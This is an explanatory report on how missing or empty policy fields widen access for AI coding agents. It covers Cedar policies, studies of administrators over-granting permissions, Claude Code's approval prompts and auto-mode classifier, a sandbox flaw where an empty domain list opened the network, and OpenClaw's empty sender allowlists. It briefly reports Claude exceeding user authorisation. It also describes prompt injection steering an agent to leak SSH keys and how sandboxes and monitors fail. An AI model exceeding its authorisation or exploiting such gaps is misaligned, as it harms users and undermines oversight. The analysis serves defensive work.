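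AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the usual rules, under which a call is denied if a forbid policy matches or if no policy matches. It doesn't mention policies that raise errors. Its sample policy permits a refund if the user's name is John and `context.input.amount < 500`. The policy checks that the username exists before reading it, but doesn't do the same for the amount. Omitting that check is safe because the limit is in a permit policy. Under Cedar's standard behaviour, a call without an amount would raise an error, and the gateway would deny it by default.

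Suppose a customer instead permitted all refunds and forbade those with `context.input.amount >= 500`. If AgentCore follows Cedar's standard behaviour, it would allow a refund call without an amount. The tool might then reject the call or refund the full price of the order.

AgentCore's checks may prevent this. AWS generates a Cedar schema from the descriptions of the tools, which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. It then validates policies against that schema. AWS's *policy schema constraints* states that each tool gets its own typed input structure, in which text becomes a Cedar String and whole numbers become a Long. If the schema also records which arguments are optional, the validator should reject the unguarded forbid policy.

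In the walkthrough *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policyを試してみた* ("I tried Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy"), a permit policy for ordering supplies tests `context.input has amount` before comparing the amount with a limit. But customers can ignore the validator's findings. In Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, the command that creates a forbid policy sets the validation mode to `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`.

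When AWS converts ordinary language to Cedar, it also looks for policies that allow or deny everything, or that have impossible conditions. A forbid policy with the wrong kind of `has` guard has none of these faults, so this analysis would probably not catch it.

A policy engine that is attached to the gateway but has no policies should deny every tool call, because Cedar denies by default. If no engine is attached, nothing checks the calls against a policy, so presumably only the gateway's own authentication applies. An agent that reaches a tool without going through the gateway also avoids the policy check.

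AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* states that policies apply only to tools, and that the gateway always allows prompts (reusable instructions) and resources (data such as files) from MCP servers. Even a policy engine that denies every tool call therefore can't stop an agent from reading sensitive files that a customer keeps as MCP resources.

Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, can run Cedar policies without a gateway. Its *Cedar Authorization* calls the design fail-closed because it denies every tool call if it can't establish the user's identity. That covers a missing user, but if the model leaves out a tool argument that a forbid policy tests, the outcome still depends on Cedar's rule for errors, so the policy author needs the `unless` form there too.

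## Experiments on how people read and keep defaults

Whether a policy author writes the safe or unsafe version of the `share_file` rule depends partly on what they expect to happen when `audience` is missing. No published experiment appears to have tested such expectations directly by showing people one policy with a missing field and another with an empty list, and asking what each allows. Such tests also seem to be lacking for firewall rules, AWS policies, Rego and Cedar.

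Researchers have studied related questions, though, and their results bear on three ways in which an omission can leave access wider than anyone wanted:

- Someone misreads what the omission does.
- Someone keeps the default that came with the product, without making a decision about it.
- Someone removes a restriction to make an error go away.

The best evidence is on the removal of restrictions. There is also new evidence on people who approve agents' actions one at a time.

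### Experts leave gaps when they describe a policy

Fisler and Krishnamurthi (2009), in *Escape From the Matrix*, interviewed 12 computer science professors about software for handling job applications to their department. All of the professors knew the hiring process well. In each 20- to 30-minute interview, the researchers asked for "security" requirements, then about any roles and documents the professor had not mentioned.

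Taken literally, the professors' first statements would have produced a dozen incomplete and inconsistent policies, and some problems remained after prompting. Only four professors mentioned that a person's roles could overlap or change. For example, a graduate student who can read applications might apply for a job in the same year, and should then lose access to competitors' files. Only one professor worked through the roles systematically.

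The professors often filled these gaps by analogy, whereas a policy engine would have applied its omission default. Nine of them stated rules of the form "treat X the same as Y". One proposed that technical staff should by default have the same access as graduate students, because some of the staff were graduate students, a rule that neither default deny nor default allow would implement.

The study is small and limited to one department, and the professors knew that other people would help settle the final policy. Its participants were also more technical than most people who will configure an agent, so ordinary users probably leave at least as many gaps. The researchers noted what interviewees said about default decisions but did not report how many expected the default to be permit or deny.

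### Misreading the combined effect of rules

The best experiments on misreading are about Windows file permissions. A person's access to a file depends on the entries for that person and for every group they belong to, and a deny entry can override an allow entry. Someone with no entry of their own may therefore still have access through a group.

In a laboratory study published in 2005, Maxion and Reeder compared the Windows XP permissions window with their own interface, Salmon, which showed the access each user would end up with. People using Salmon set permissions correctly more often.

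Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2008), in *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies*, tested an expandable grid against the same Windows interface. The Windows interface lists rules that the user has to combine mentally. The grid shows the combined effect of all the rules in a matrix whose rows and columns the user can expand for more detail, according to CERIAS's *Expandable Grids*. In a study with 36 participants, the grid did far better than the Windows interface on a broad range of tasks.

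Both results support the claim that people misjudge the combined effect of a set of rules, and that displaying the outcome helps. They are weaker evidence about omissions, because the new interfaces changed several things at once and the tasks involved more than missing entries. The grid still suits the problem, because it can show whether a person has access to a file even if no rule mentions that person. A policy editor for agents could do the same by listing a few websites next to `allowedDomains: []` and showing whether the agent can reach each one.

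People may also misjudge the default itself. In an earlier experiment that Fisler and Krishnamurthi discuss, novices tried to turn organisations' existing privacy policies into formal rules. One of their difficulties was that they wrote statements denying access instead of permitting it. Under default deny, a prohibition is redundant unless some other rule grants the access, so a person who writes one may not know what the default is. They may also just be copying the original policy's wording.

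Administrators who granted access to Google's `system:authenticated` group probably also misread what they were granting, but they misread a name they had typed, so these grants are weak evidence of how people read a blank.

### Keeping the default that came with the product

People can also end up with a permissive setting without reading it. For *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations* (2018), Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues interviewed six system operators over internet chat and then surveyed 221 current and former operators, nearly half of whom worked in Germany. About 77% said they had made a configuration mistake that affected security. That share rose to 89% when the survey listed specific mistakes.

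When surveyed about what had contributed to the misconfigurations they had come across, operators cited "usage of defaults" more often than any other system-related factor, including complexity and poor documentation. The six interviewees had rarely mentioned defaults. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that operators may have been uncomfortable discussing defaults because others see relying on them as a personal failure.

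This is weak evidence that people keep unsafe defaults. An operator who chose "usage of defaults" could have meant a factory password, an open port or a missing firewall rule. The survey counted the operators who had encountered this factor, so it can't show what share of misconfigurations the factor caused. It also relied on operators' memory and had no comparison group.

The survey also can't separate keeping a default from misunderstanding it. Nearly 79% of the operators chose lack of knowledge as a factor, and someone who doesn't know a setting exists will usually keep its default. According to one interviewee, who led a team of database administrators, another reason is that people setting up a new system usually care more about getting it to work than about finding out which switches make it secure.

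Dietrich and colleagues cite a well-known case from early 2015, when anyone on the internet could access more than 40,000 MongoDB databases without a login. One contained millions of Mexican voting records. Operators have to turn on MongoDB's access control themselves, so most of these databases probably still had the default setting. But a scan from outside can't show whether an operator never thought about logins or decided against them.

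Wool's firewall surveys come closer to a before-and-after comparison, since they found fewer errors in the versions with safer defaults. None of these studies randomly assigned people a permissive or a strict default, which would be the clearest test of the default's effect.

### Widening access to clear an error

A strict default sometimes refuses a legitimate request, and the person who repairs the policy may then open it too far. Xu and colleagues examined such repairs in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017). Many of the security mistakes they found came from trial and error, as administrators changed settings to get around a refusal they didn't fully understand. *Multiview*, by Shen, Shan and Zhou, reports that 38.1% of the cases in that study introduced a security misconfiguration. Cases that leave a public record are probably harder than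 average, so the rate among all repairs could be lower.

In a typical example from *Multiview*, the web server Apache can't display a page because it lacks permission to pass through one of the folders above the file. The narrow fix is to give Apache that permission on that folder. Common advice online is to run `chmod 777` on everything from the home directory down, which lets every account on the machine read, change and run the files there. In another Apache case, the top-voted answer was to turn off the server's access control entirely. One of Dietrich and colleagues' interviewees also mentioned online tutorials that recommend `chmod 777`, and said an experienced operator would never use it that way.

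Shen and colleagues built a tool, also called Multiview, that looks for narrower repairs:

1. It turns off access checks at different levels and retries the refused request, to find the rules responsible.
2. It loosens those rules in different ways, for example by changing who has access or which folder the rule covers, and keeps the changes that grant the least.
3. It replays other requests to show what else each change would allow.

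The administrator then chooses one. In a test on 112 real failures from eight systems, the tool successfully diagnosed 89.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which 11 system professionals and nine graduate students worked on five real access problems. The share of insecure repairs was 44.0% without the tool and 2.0% with it, and diagnosis took 62% less time on average with the tool. If half of the 100 repairs used the tool, that is 22 insecure repairs out of 50 without it and one out of 50 with it.

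This is the strongest evidence for any of the three mechanisms, because people made actual repairs and the study compared two conditions. The sample was small, and the tool's own developers designed the test, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. The result also suggests that many insecure repairs are avoidable, since participants chose much safer ones when they could see the alternatives and their consequences.

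Most software gives administrators much less help than this. Xu and colleagues argue that inadequate feedback is a fundamental cause of the trial and error. In *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, Shen, Shan and Zhou name uninformative log messages as one of the main reasons administrators grant too many permissions. Hashmi, in *Mapping Community Responses to Cloud Security Misconfigurations*, describes a review of 251,000 Stack Overflow posts about cloud security and privacy. The review also lists usability failures and poor support among the main causes of errors.

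Saltzer and Schroeder were right that people notice and report a mistaken refusal, but their argument for fail-safe defaults also requires the fix to be about as narrow as the mistake. In more than a third of the cases Xu and colleagues studied, the fix created a security problem. The easiest fix is often to delete a field that narrows access, such as `resourceNames` in Kubernetes, and a later reader has no way to tell that a restriction was once there.

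### What the 93% approval figure measures

When no rule covers an action, many coding agents ask the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the product's permissions at the time as deliberately conservative, with a prompt before every file write and shell command. The default for a missing rule was therefore to ask rather than to allow or deny, and its safety depended on how well people answered.

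In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of manual permission prompts. Anthropic did not say how many users or prompts this covered, over what period, or whether it excluded the automatic approvals that users can set up. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a figure of 97%. The increase could equally come from people becoming less careful, better models, different users or a different way of counting.

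Neither figure measures how often people approve something they should have refused. Suppose 3 in every 100 prompts are for harmful actions. A user who reads every prompt and refuses exactly those three approves 97% of prompts, but so does a user who refuses three at random and approves nearly all of the harmful actions.

Anthropic suggests that users click through prompts by reflex, and points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This shows that people will say no to Claude when they have something substantial to read. But the gap between 3% and 39% is only suggestive evidence of reflexive approval, because people reject plans for many reasons, such as disliking the proposed design, and a plan is much more likely than a routine command to need changes.

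### An experiment with a planted dangerous command

A better test is to plant a harmful request and see who catches it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky.

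The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

With both checks in place, 110 dangerous commands, or about 10%, would still have got through. The human reviewer would have caught only six that auto mode missed.

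The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue with agents. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned the number of earlier prompts. People who click quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt more often, and may also have been less careful from the start.

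Even if fatigue explains the whole decline, it can't explain most of the approvals. The testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, before they had seen many prompts in that session. Some may have already had a habit of approving prompts from earlier work, and others may not have recognised the danger. The test environment probably mattered too, since a destructive command there would have done them no harm. Developers might be more careful with their own code, so 13.6% is a doubtful estimate of how they behave at work.

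Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The sample also included only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

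All of these figures come from the company that sells the product, which was arguing for a new default. The planted-command experiment is still hard to dismiss, because manual approval would be a weak safeguard even if real users did several times better than 13.6%.

### Does a strict default defeat itself?

A common objection to strict defaults for agents is that constant prompts teach people to approve everything, or to turn the check off. The figures on what Anthropic's users do with their settings give it considerable support:

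- In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt.
- According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`. That rule looks limited to one program, but Python can run other commands, so in practice it allows almost anything.
- 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
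- A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of rule writers, about half did. The users with very broad rules had replaced the strict default that applies when no rule is written with an explicit grant that was probably much wider than their task needed.

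The numbers don't show that fatigue caused all of this. Some developers run agents in disposable environments, where bypassing the prompts may be reasonable. The 62% also includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" once, whatever they did afterwards. But the overall pattern fits the idea that people change defaults mainly when the defaults get in their way. An open database doesn't interrupt anyone, so its owner leaves it alone, whereas a prompt before every command gives the user a reason, many times a day, to change the setting.

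The objection is much stronger against asking the user than against refusing. If a policy doesn't list a website, the software can refuse the request and give the agent the reason, and the agent can often finish the task another way without anyone having to click anything. Auto mode handles blocked actions this way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if it is running without a user present.

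Automatic refusal also has drawbacks. In Anthropic's tests before release, auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded what the user authorised. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, though its later experiment suggests that few people review that carefully. When the agent can't work around a refusal, a person has to deal with it and may widen the policy, as the administrators did in Xu and colleagues' study. Judging by the *Multiview* experiment, a refusal that names the missing entry and offers the narrowest change would reduce that risk.

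A rule that someone wrote to avoid permission prompts can also weaken the check that replaces those prompts. In Claude Code, allow rules take effect before the auto mode model checks a command, so `Bash(python:*)` would have let every Python command skip that check. Anthropic therefore made auto mode ignore allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run. These rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

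On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Users who had set their own default kept it, while those who had never chosen one moved to auto mode. The planted-command experiment suggests that the switch made most of the second group safer, but it also changed the meaning of a missing `defaultMode` setting from "ask me" to "let a model decide" without any edit to their files.

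Nobody seems to have tested the objection directly in an experiment. To do so, researchers would randomly assign developers to see many prompts or few, include the same dangerous command in both sets, and record who approves it and who turns the prompts off. Anthropic's comparison of people with a model can't show how much better people would do if they saw fewer prompts.

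## Claude Code's sandbox: an empty list of allowed domains

A sandbox uses the operating system to confine a coding agent's commands to certain files and websites, so most of them can run without the user's approval. In November 2025, two people independently reported that Claude Code's sandbox allowed access to the whole internet when its list of permitted websites was empty, although according to the documentation, an empty list would block all network access. The flaw is known as CVE-2025-66479.

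### What the network sandbox is for

Coding agents read a lot of text that their users didn't write, such as web pages, bug reports and other people's code. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in that text, hoping the agent will follow them. The agent might then read a private key and send it to the attacker's server.

The network sandbox is supposed to stop the second step. In its November 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised that Claude could not contact any domain the user hadn't explicitly allowed, even if an attacker manipulated it. Anthropic also warned that without network isolation, an agent could leak files such as SSH keys, which give access to other machines. Limits on file access alone wouldn't prevent this, because sandboxed commands could by default read almost every file on the computer.

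Users who turn on the sandbox often go without permission prompts, because the sandbox is supposed to limit what a command can do. If it doesn't, they have neither the prompts nor a working sandbox to protect them.

Anthropic publishes the code behind the sandbox as a separate open-source library, `sandbox-runtime`. The library's documentation specified that `allowedDomains: []` meant no network access.

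### How "none" became "all"

In outline, the library decided whether to restrict the network like this:

```
allowedDomains = settings for this call ?? general settings ?? []
needsNetworkProxy = allowedDomains.length > 0
needsNetworkRestriction = needsNetworkProxy
```

1. The `??` operator uses the value on its left unless that value is null or undefined. The library therefore looked for a list in the settings for the particular call, then in the general settings. If it found neither, it used an empty list.
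2. It checked whether the list had any entries, to decide whether it needed a proxy. The proxy is a program outside the sandbox that checks the hostname of each connection against the list.
3. It used the same answer to decide whether to restrict the network at all. According to the security company Miggo, this was the key flaw.

The second step is reasonable, because blocking every domain doesn't require a filter. But neither does allowing every domain, and the third step allowed everything whenever no filter was needed.

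| `allowedDomains` | Is the length above zero? | Expected behaviour | Actual behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing (`undefined`) | No | Allow all network access | Allow all network access |
| `[]` | No | Block all network access | Allow all network access |
| `["example.com"]` | Yes | Allow only example.com | Allow only example.com |

Deleting `example.com` from the list in the last row would therefore have opened the whole internet. The flaw affected both macOS and Linux.

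The `??` operator in the first line of the code caused another problem. Suppose a program's general settings allowed only `example.com`, and the program passed `[]` with one risky command to block all its network access. The operator would have kept the empty list and ignored the general one, giving the risky command more access than all the others.

### The repair

One true-or-false value can describe only two states, and the table has three. Version 0.0.16 of the library fixed the flaw by using two values:

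```
needsNetworkRestriction = hasNetworkConfig
needsNetworkProxy = allowedDomains.length > 0
```

The first value determines whether to restrict traffic, and the second whether to run a filtering proxy. With an empty list, the library now restricts traffic but doesn't run the proxy. On Linux, Miggo explains, the library starts the command in a new network namespace, a separate set of network connections that is initially empty. The command can't reach anything unless the library also connects it to the proxy.

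The repaired code checks whether the settings contained any network configuration. Treating every empty list as "block everything" would also have cut off network access for programs whose settings included no network limits, because the code replaced a missing list with `[]` before testing it.

### What a missing setting does now

After the fix, the library still doesn't restrict the network if the network section is missing. Windows likewise doesn't restrict access when an access list is missing. If a program that writes the settings drops empty fields, and the network section with them, the sandbox will again allow unrestricted network access.

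Claude Code now behaves differently from the repaired library. According to Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026, the sandbox is off by default. Once a user turns it on, the allowed domains "start empty". A missing list should therefore have the same effect as an empty one, and neither gives commands unrestricted network access in the ordinary modes.

In Claude Code, an empty list means that nobody has approved a domain yet, rather than "allow nothing" or "allow everything". When a command needs a domain that isn't on the list, Claude Code normally asks the user. In auto mode, Claude names the hosts that the command needs, and the classifier reviews them.

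Someone who wants to cut off all sandboxed commands from the internet has to change several other settings, each with its own omission default:

| Setting left out | What Claude Code does |
| --- | --- |
| `enabled` | Runs commands without the sandbox |
| `allowedDomains` | Starts with an empty list and seeks approval for new domains |
| `strictAllowlist` | Lets the user or the classifier approve unlisted domains. In the mode that bypasses permission checks, allows every domain that isn't explicitly denied |
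| `allowUnsandboxedCommands` | Lets Claude retry a failed command outside the sandbox, usually after a further check |
| `failIfUnavailable` | Runs commands without the sandbox if it can't start |

In version 2.1.219 or later, setting `strictAllowlist` to true makes the sandbox block unlisted domains without asking the user. The fix made an empty list safer, but a user who relies on that list alone can still allow much more network access than they intended.

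Claude Code adds domains from the permission rules for its web-fetching tool to those in `allowedDomains`, and it merges lists from several settings files. An administrator who writes `[]` in the organisation's settings therefore doesn't remove domains that a developer has added elsewhere. To exclude those, the administrator has to set `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore developers' entries. Even then, the sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, not the web-fetching tool or local MCP servers.

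Other agent sandboxes handle an empty list in different ways. Blaxel, which also has an `allowedDomains` field, documents that an empty one allows every domain not on its list of forbidden domains. According to Modal's *Networking and security*, passing empty allowlists blocks all outbound traffic, and allowing everything requires a wildcard. Modal's sample Go code puts each list inside another object, which should let the software distinguish an empty list from a missing one. Someone who copied an empty `allowedDomains` from Claude Code's settings to Blaxel's would get an open network, even though neither product had a bug.

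### From the public issue to the CVE

The flaw was public for about a week before Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code:

- **20 October 2025:** The sandbox became generally available in Claude Code.
- **18 November:** Ben Drucker, whom Snyk's *Protection Mechanism Failure Affecting @anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime package* (2025) credits with the discovery, raised the problem publicly on GitHub.
- **21 November:** The security researcher Aonan Guan, who had found it independently by reading the library's code, reported it to Anthropic through the bug bounty platform HackerOne. The report included a demonstration in Claude Code.
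- **24 November:** Anthropic released version 0.0.16 of the library.
- **26 November:** Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0.55, which contained the repair.
- **4 December:** The CVE record became public, two days after the number was reserved.

It is unclear exactly which Claude Code users were exposed. CIRCL's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, a copy of Anthropic's advisory, lists every version of the library before 0.0.16 as affected if the policy "did not configure any allowed domains". That wording covers missing lists as well as empty ones. Guan used an empty list to confirm the flaw in Claude Code 2.0.50 and 2.0.54 on Linux.

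In an earlier test, described in *Testing Claude Code's Sandboxing Feature*, tomioka turned on the sandbox in version 2.0.31 on macOS. The settings file shown had a rule against fetching pages from GitHub and no allowed domains. When Claude tried to copy a GitHub repository, the proxy refused the connection, although the code above wouldn't have started a proxy with those settings. Version 2.0.31 may have worked differently, or another settings file may have listed a domain. Either way, the test suggests that some users who had never written a list did have a working network sandbox for at least part of the period.

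### Was it really a low-severity flaw?

The CVE record rates the flaw as low severity, at 1.8 out of 10. OpenCVE (2025) lists the assumptions behind the score: an attacker needs local access and high privileges, the attack works only under particular conditions, and it causes a limited loss of confidentiality and no harm to other systems.

Guan thinks this underestimates the danger to people who relied on the documented behaviour. The assumption about conditions is fair, since the flaw affected only policies without allowed domains. The others are harder to defend for a coding agent. An attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't need an account on the victim's computer, only a way to get the agent to read their text. The loss of confidentiality could also be serious, because Anthropic's documentation lists stolen SSH keys as a possible result of running without network isolation. In Guan's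 tests, sandboxed commands could send data to outside servers and scan the internal network.

A score of 1.8 understates the risk for someone who had set `[]` to protect secrets from an agent that read untrusted text, but it may be defensible for the library considered alone. The flaw didn't let anyone take control of Claude, so an attacker would have needed a successful prompt injection or some other way to run commands. The limits on files still applied, and Guan didn't report any real attacks. Users with an empty list had the same network access as the many users who had never turned on the sandbox, although they were more likely to have stopped reviewing individual commands.

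### Who should have been told?

Anthropic assigned the CVE to `sandbox-runtime` and didn't publish a separate one for Claude Code. Guan says that when he requested one, Anthropic replied that the root cause was in the library.

That is a reasonable basis for deciding where the CVE belongs. Other products use the library too. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, for example, describes how GitLab's agent platform installs it. A CVE for the library lets security tools warn the developers of every product that depends on it. (GitLab's sample settings list five domains, so they wouldn't have triggered the flaw.)

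Guan objects that Claude Code's users don't usually know which libraries it contains. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, he argued that a team with the vulnerable settings "had no way to know the sandbox was effectively off" and received no notice afterwards. The article is mainly about a later, unrelated bypass of the same sandbox, and Anthropic's reply in it addresses only that later bypass.

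A user could have found out by asking Claude to run a command that connected to an outside server, so "no way to know" is a little too strong. But few people would think to test a setting that was documented so clearly.

Guan also criticised the release notes for Claude Code 2.0.55 for not mentioning a security fix. He identified the relevant entry as one about "proxy DNS resolution" (how the proxy looks up internet names). That entry may have described a different change, in which case the notes left out the fix entirely.

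For comparison, he pointed to a critical flaw in React, a widely used library for building websites. Both Meta, which developed React, and Vercel, which makes the Next.js framework built on it, published security advisories. Their response shows that a company can warn a product's users even when the root cause is in a library. The React flaw was far more severe, though, so the example doesn't establish that every library bug needs two advisories.

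Anthropic's stated reason explains why it assigned the CVE to the library, but not why it didn't tell Claude Code's users. They needed to know even after the fix, because installing the new version couldn't undo a leak. Someone who had run an agent with `allowedDomains: []` in early November had good reason to check the network logs and replace any exposed passwords or keys.

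## OpenClaw: empty sender lists that admitted everyone

The allowed domains in Claude Code's sandbox limit where an agent can send data. A list of permitted senders limits who can give the agent instructions. OpenClaw, an open-source program that its package listing on Vulners calls a "Personal AI Assistant", keeps such a list for each chat service it connects to. In March 2026, three security advisories described empty lists that let people in. (Older articles may use the program's former names, Moltbot and Clawdbot, which Wiz's *CVE-2026-35649* gives.)

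OpenClaw connects to each chat service through a plugin called a channel. When a message arrives, the plugin checks the sender and, if the sender passes, hands the message to the agent. The agent may have tools that run commands and edit files, and it answers in the same chat. A stranger who passes the check can therefore ask the agent directly for what they want, without needing a prompt injection attack.

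Later checks may not stop senders whom an empty list has admitted. According to OpenClaw's *Policy rule reference*, the sandbox is off if nobody has set its mode, and the default security mode for running commands is `full`, the most permissive of its three settings.

### Synology Chat: an allowlist with nobody on it

Synology Chat is a messaging service for Synology's storage servers. OpenClaw's plugin for it has a `dmPolicy` setting that controls who can send direct messages. `open` admits any sender, `disabled` admits none, and `allowlist`, the default, admits the users listed in `allowedUserIds`. An empty list under `allowlist` should admit nobody, since operators who want to admit everyone can use `open`.

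In versions 2026.2.22 and 2026.2.23 it admitted everyone. The advisory, as reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-GW85-XP4Q-5GP9* (2026), traces this to three steps:

1. If the operator didn't choose a policy, the plugin used `allowlist`.
2. A helper function treated an empty `allowedUserIds` as permission for all users.
3. The code that received messages relied on that helper when the policy was `allowlist`.

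An operator who connected the service without setting either field therefore had an allowlist that admitted every sender. An attacker still had to be able to send messages through that Synology Chat server, so the most likely intruder was a colleague or another member of the household.

OpenClaw's maintainers released the fix in version 2026.2.24 by 25 February, about a week before the advisory appeared. Severity ratings for the flaw vary widely. The maintainers rated it medium. GitLab's *GHSA-gw85-xp4q-5gp9* (2026) lists a score of 4.3 out of 10, VulnCheck's *OpenClaw 2026.2.22 < 2026.2.24* lists 8.3, and OSV's *CVE-2026-31998* (2026) lists 9.8.

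The scores differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions about the attacker's access and the damage the agent makes possible. The lowest is for an attacker who already has some access and can cause only a limited loss of integrity, with no loss of confidentiality. The highest, 9.8, is for an attacker who starts with no access and gains complete control. Neither fits well. A Synology sender usually has an account, which doesn't match the highest score, and an agent that can read private files and reply to the sender can leak them, which the lowest score leaves out. The right score depends on which tools the operator gave the agent, so no single score fits every installation.

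### BlueBubbles: pairing that never happened

BlueBubbles connects OpenClaw to Apple's iMessage. Its default `dmPolicy` is `pairing`. Under this policy, a message from an unknown sender creates a request for the owner to approve, and the agent doesn't see the message. Senders in the `allowFrom` list skip this step.

OSV's *GHSA-jwf4-8wf4-jf2m* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-22170, explains that an empty or missing `allowFrom` made the plugin accept unknown senders under both `pairing` and `allowlist`. Pairing therefore failed for the people it was designed for, those who hadn't listed anyone yet. The flaw affected every version up to 2026.2.21-2, and version 2026.2.22 fixed it.

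The cause was a special case in a function that several parts of OpenClaw can share:

```
if (allowFrom.length === 0) {
    return true;
}
```

OpenClaw's *fix(security): fail closed parsed chat allowlist* changes `true` to `false`. It also adds tests that, when the list is empty, the plugin drops the message under `allowlist` and creates a request under `pairing`. Another new test covers reactions, such as a thumbs-up, which had also bypassed the check.

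The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity, at 5.3. The maintainers reasoned that the plugin is optional and that most people who use it have a private Apple identity that few outsiders can reach. They accepted that the risk is higher if the address is public or the agent has broad tools. The assumption that few outsiders can reach the address is a little optimistic, because an iMessage address is normally a phone number or an email address, which shops, old contacts and spammers may have. Before the fix, a message from any of them could have reached the agent as an instruction.

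### Tlon: the last removal didn't count

Tlon is a messenger in which each user has an identity called a ship, with a name such as `~zod`. The plugin's `dmAllowlist` field lists the ships that may send the agent direct messages. An operator can also name an owner, who always has access.

The plugin gets this list from OpenClaw's configuration file and from a settings store on the agent's own ship. The store lets an operator change the list from a Tlon client without restarting OpenClaw. On first run the plugin copies the file's values into the store, and afterwards it reads the store. Under the intended rule, documented in OpenClaw's *Tlon*, the file remains authoritative only for values that nobody has ever written to the store.

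The OpenClaw commit that added the store implemented a different rule. In outline:

```
allowlist = file.dmAllowlist
if (store.dmAllowlist?.length) {
    allowlist = store.dmAllowlist
}
```

The condition is false if the stored list is missing, and also false if the list is there with a length of zero. Suppose the file lists `~zod` and `~nec`, and the operator removes them from the store one at a time:

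| List in the store | Who should have access | Who had access after loading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never written | `~zod`, `~nec` | `~zod`, `~nec` |
| `["~zod"]` | `~zod` | `~zod` |
| `[]` | Only the owner | `~zod`, `~nec`, the owner |

The first removal worked, but the second undid both. According to GCVE's *GHSA-PW7H-9G6P-C378* (2026), this problem affected all versions before 2026.3.22, the version that made an explicit empty list deny everyone.

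In the Synology and BlueBubbles flaws, the code that checked senders handled an empty list incorrectly. In the Tlon flaw, the merge replaced the empty list before the check ran, so the checking code itself could have been correct. A test that passed `[]` directly to the checking function would not have caught this flaw.

An empty Synology or BlueBubbles list admitted everyone who could reach the channel, while the Tlon flaw readmitted only ships that the operator had once listed in the file. That much smaller group supports the maintainers' rating of low, although OSV's *CVE-2026-35649* (2026) lists a score of 6.3. Wiz describes the attackers as unauthenticated, which is misleading if it suggests that any stranger could get in. Still, the readmitted group may include the person the operator was trying to keep out.

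The first fix was incomplete. The commit that introduced the flaw also added a startup routine that copied the file's values into the store, and this routine treated an empty stored list as missing. After a restart, it could therefore write the old names back into the store, where they would look like the operator's own choice. OSV's *GHSA-3pm9-5j7m-59vc* (2026) lists this second flaw as affecting versions up to 2026.3.28. Version 2026.3.31 fixed it.

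The startup routine handled true-or-false settings correctly. It treated a stored `false` as a value and left it alone. The commit also used the `??` operator, which keeps an empty list, to merge `defaultAuthorizedShips`, but it did not use `??` for the other list.

### Emptying a list is how people revoke access

An operator who no longer trusts a contact removes them from the list, which leaves it empty if they were the only one. The operator probably doesn't think of an empty list as a new kind of setting that requires checking the documentation.

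For a Tlon operator who wants an agent that answers only to its owner, `[]` is the correct setting. Switching off the whole channel would also lock out the owner, and deleting the field would, under Tlon's documented rule, bring back the file's list.

An empty list can mean that nobody has configured it yet, or that somebody has just removed everyone from it. Allowing everyone may be convenient for a new user in the first case, but in the second it reverses the operator's decision, possibly one made in a hurry because a contact's account had been stolen. Software that checks only whether the list is empty can't distinguish the two cases, and getting the second wrong is far worse.

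The operator may not find out, either, since a removed contact who still has access won't complain. Tlon's startup routine logged a line when it copied a list from the file to the store, but an operator would have had to read the log and realise that the copy was a mistake.

### Why the flaw recurred

The flaws in the three plugins were in separate pieces of code, not in one shared function. The function behind the BlueBubbles flaw also seems to serve OpenClaw's ordinary iMessage channel, since the fix added an empty-list test there too. The Synology plugin had its own helper, and the Tlon flaw was in the code that merged settings. Release 2026.2.22 fixed the BlueBubbles flaw but was also the first version with the Synology flaw.

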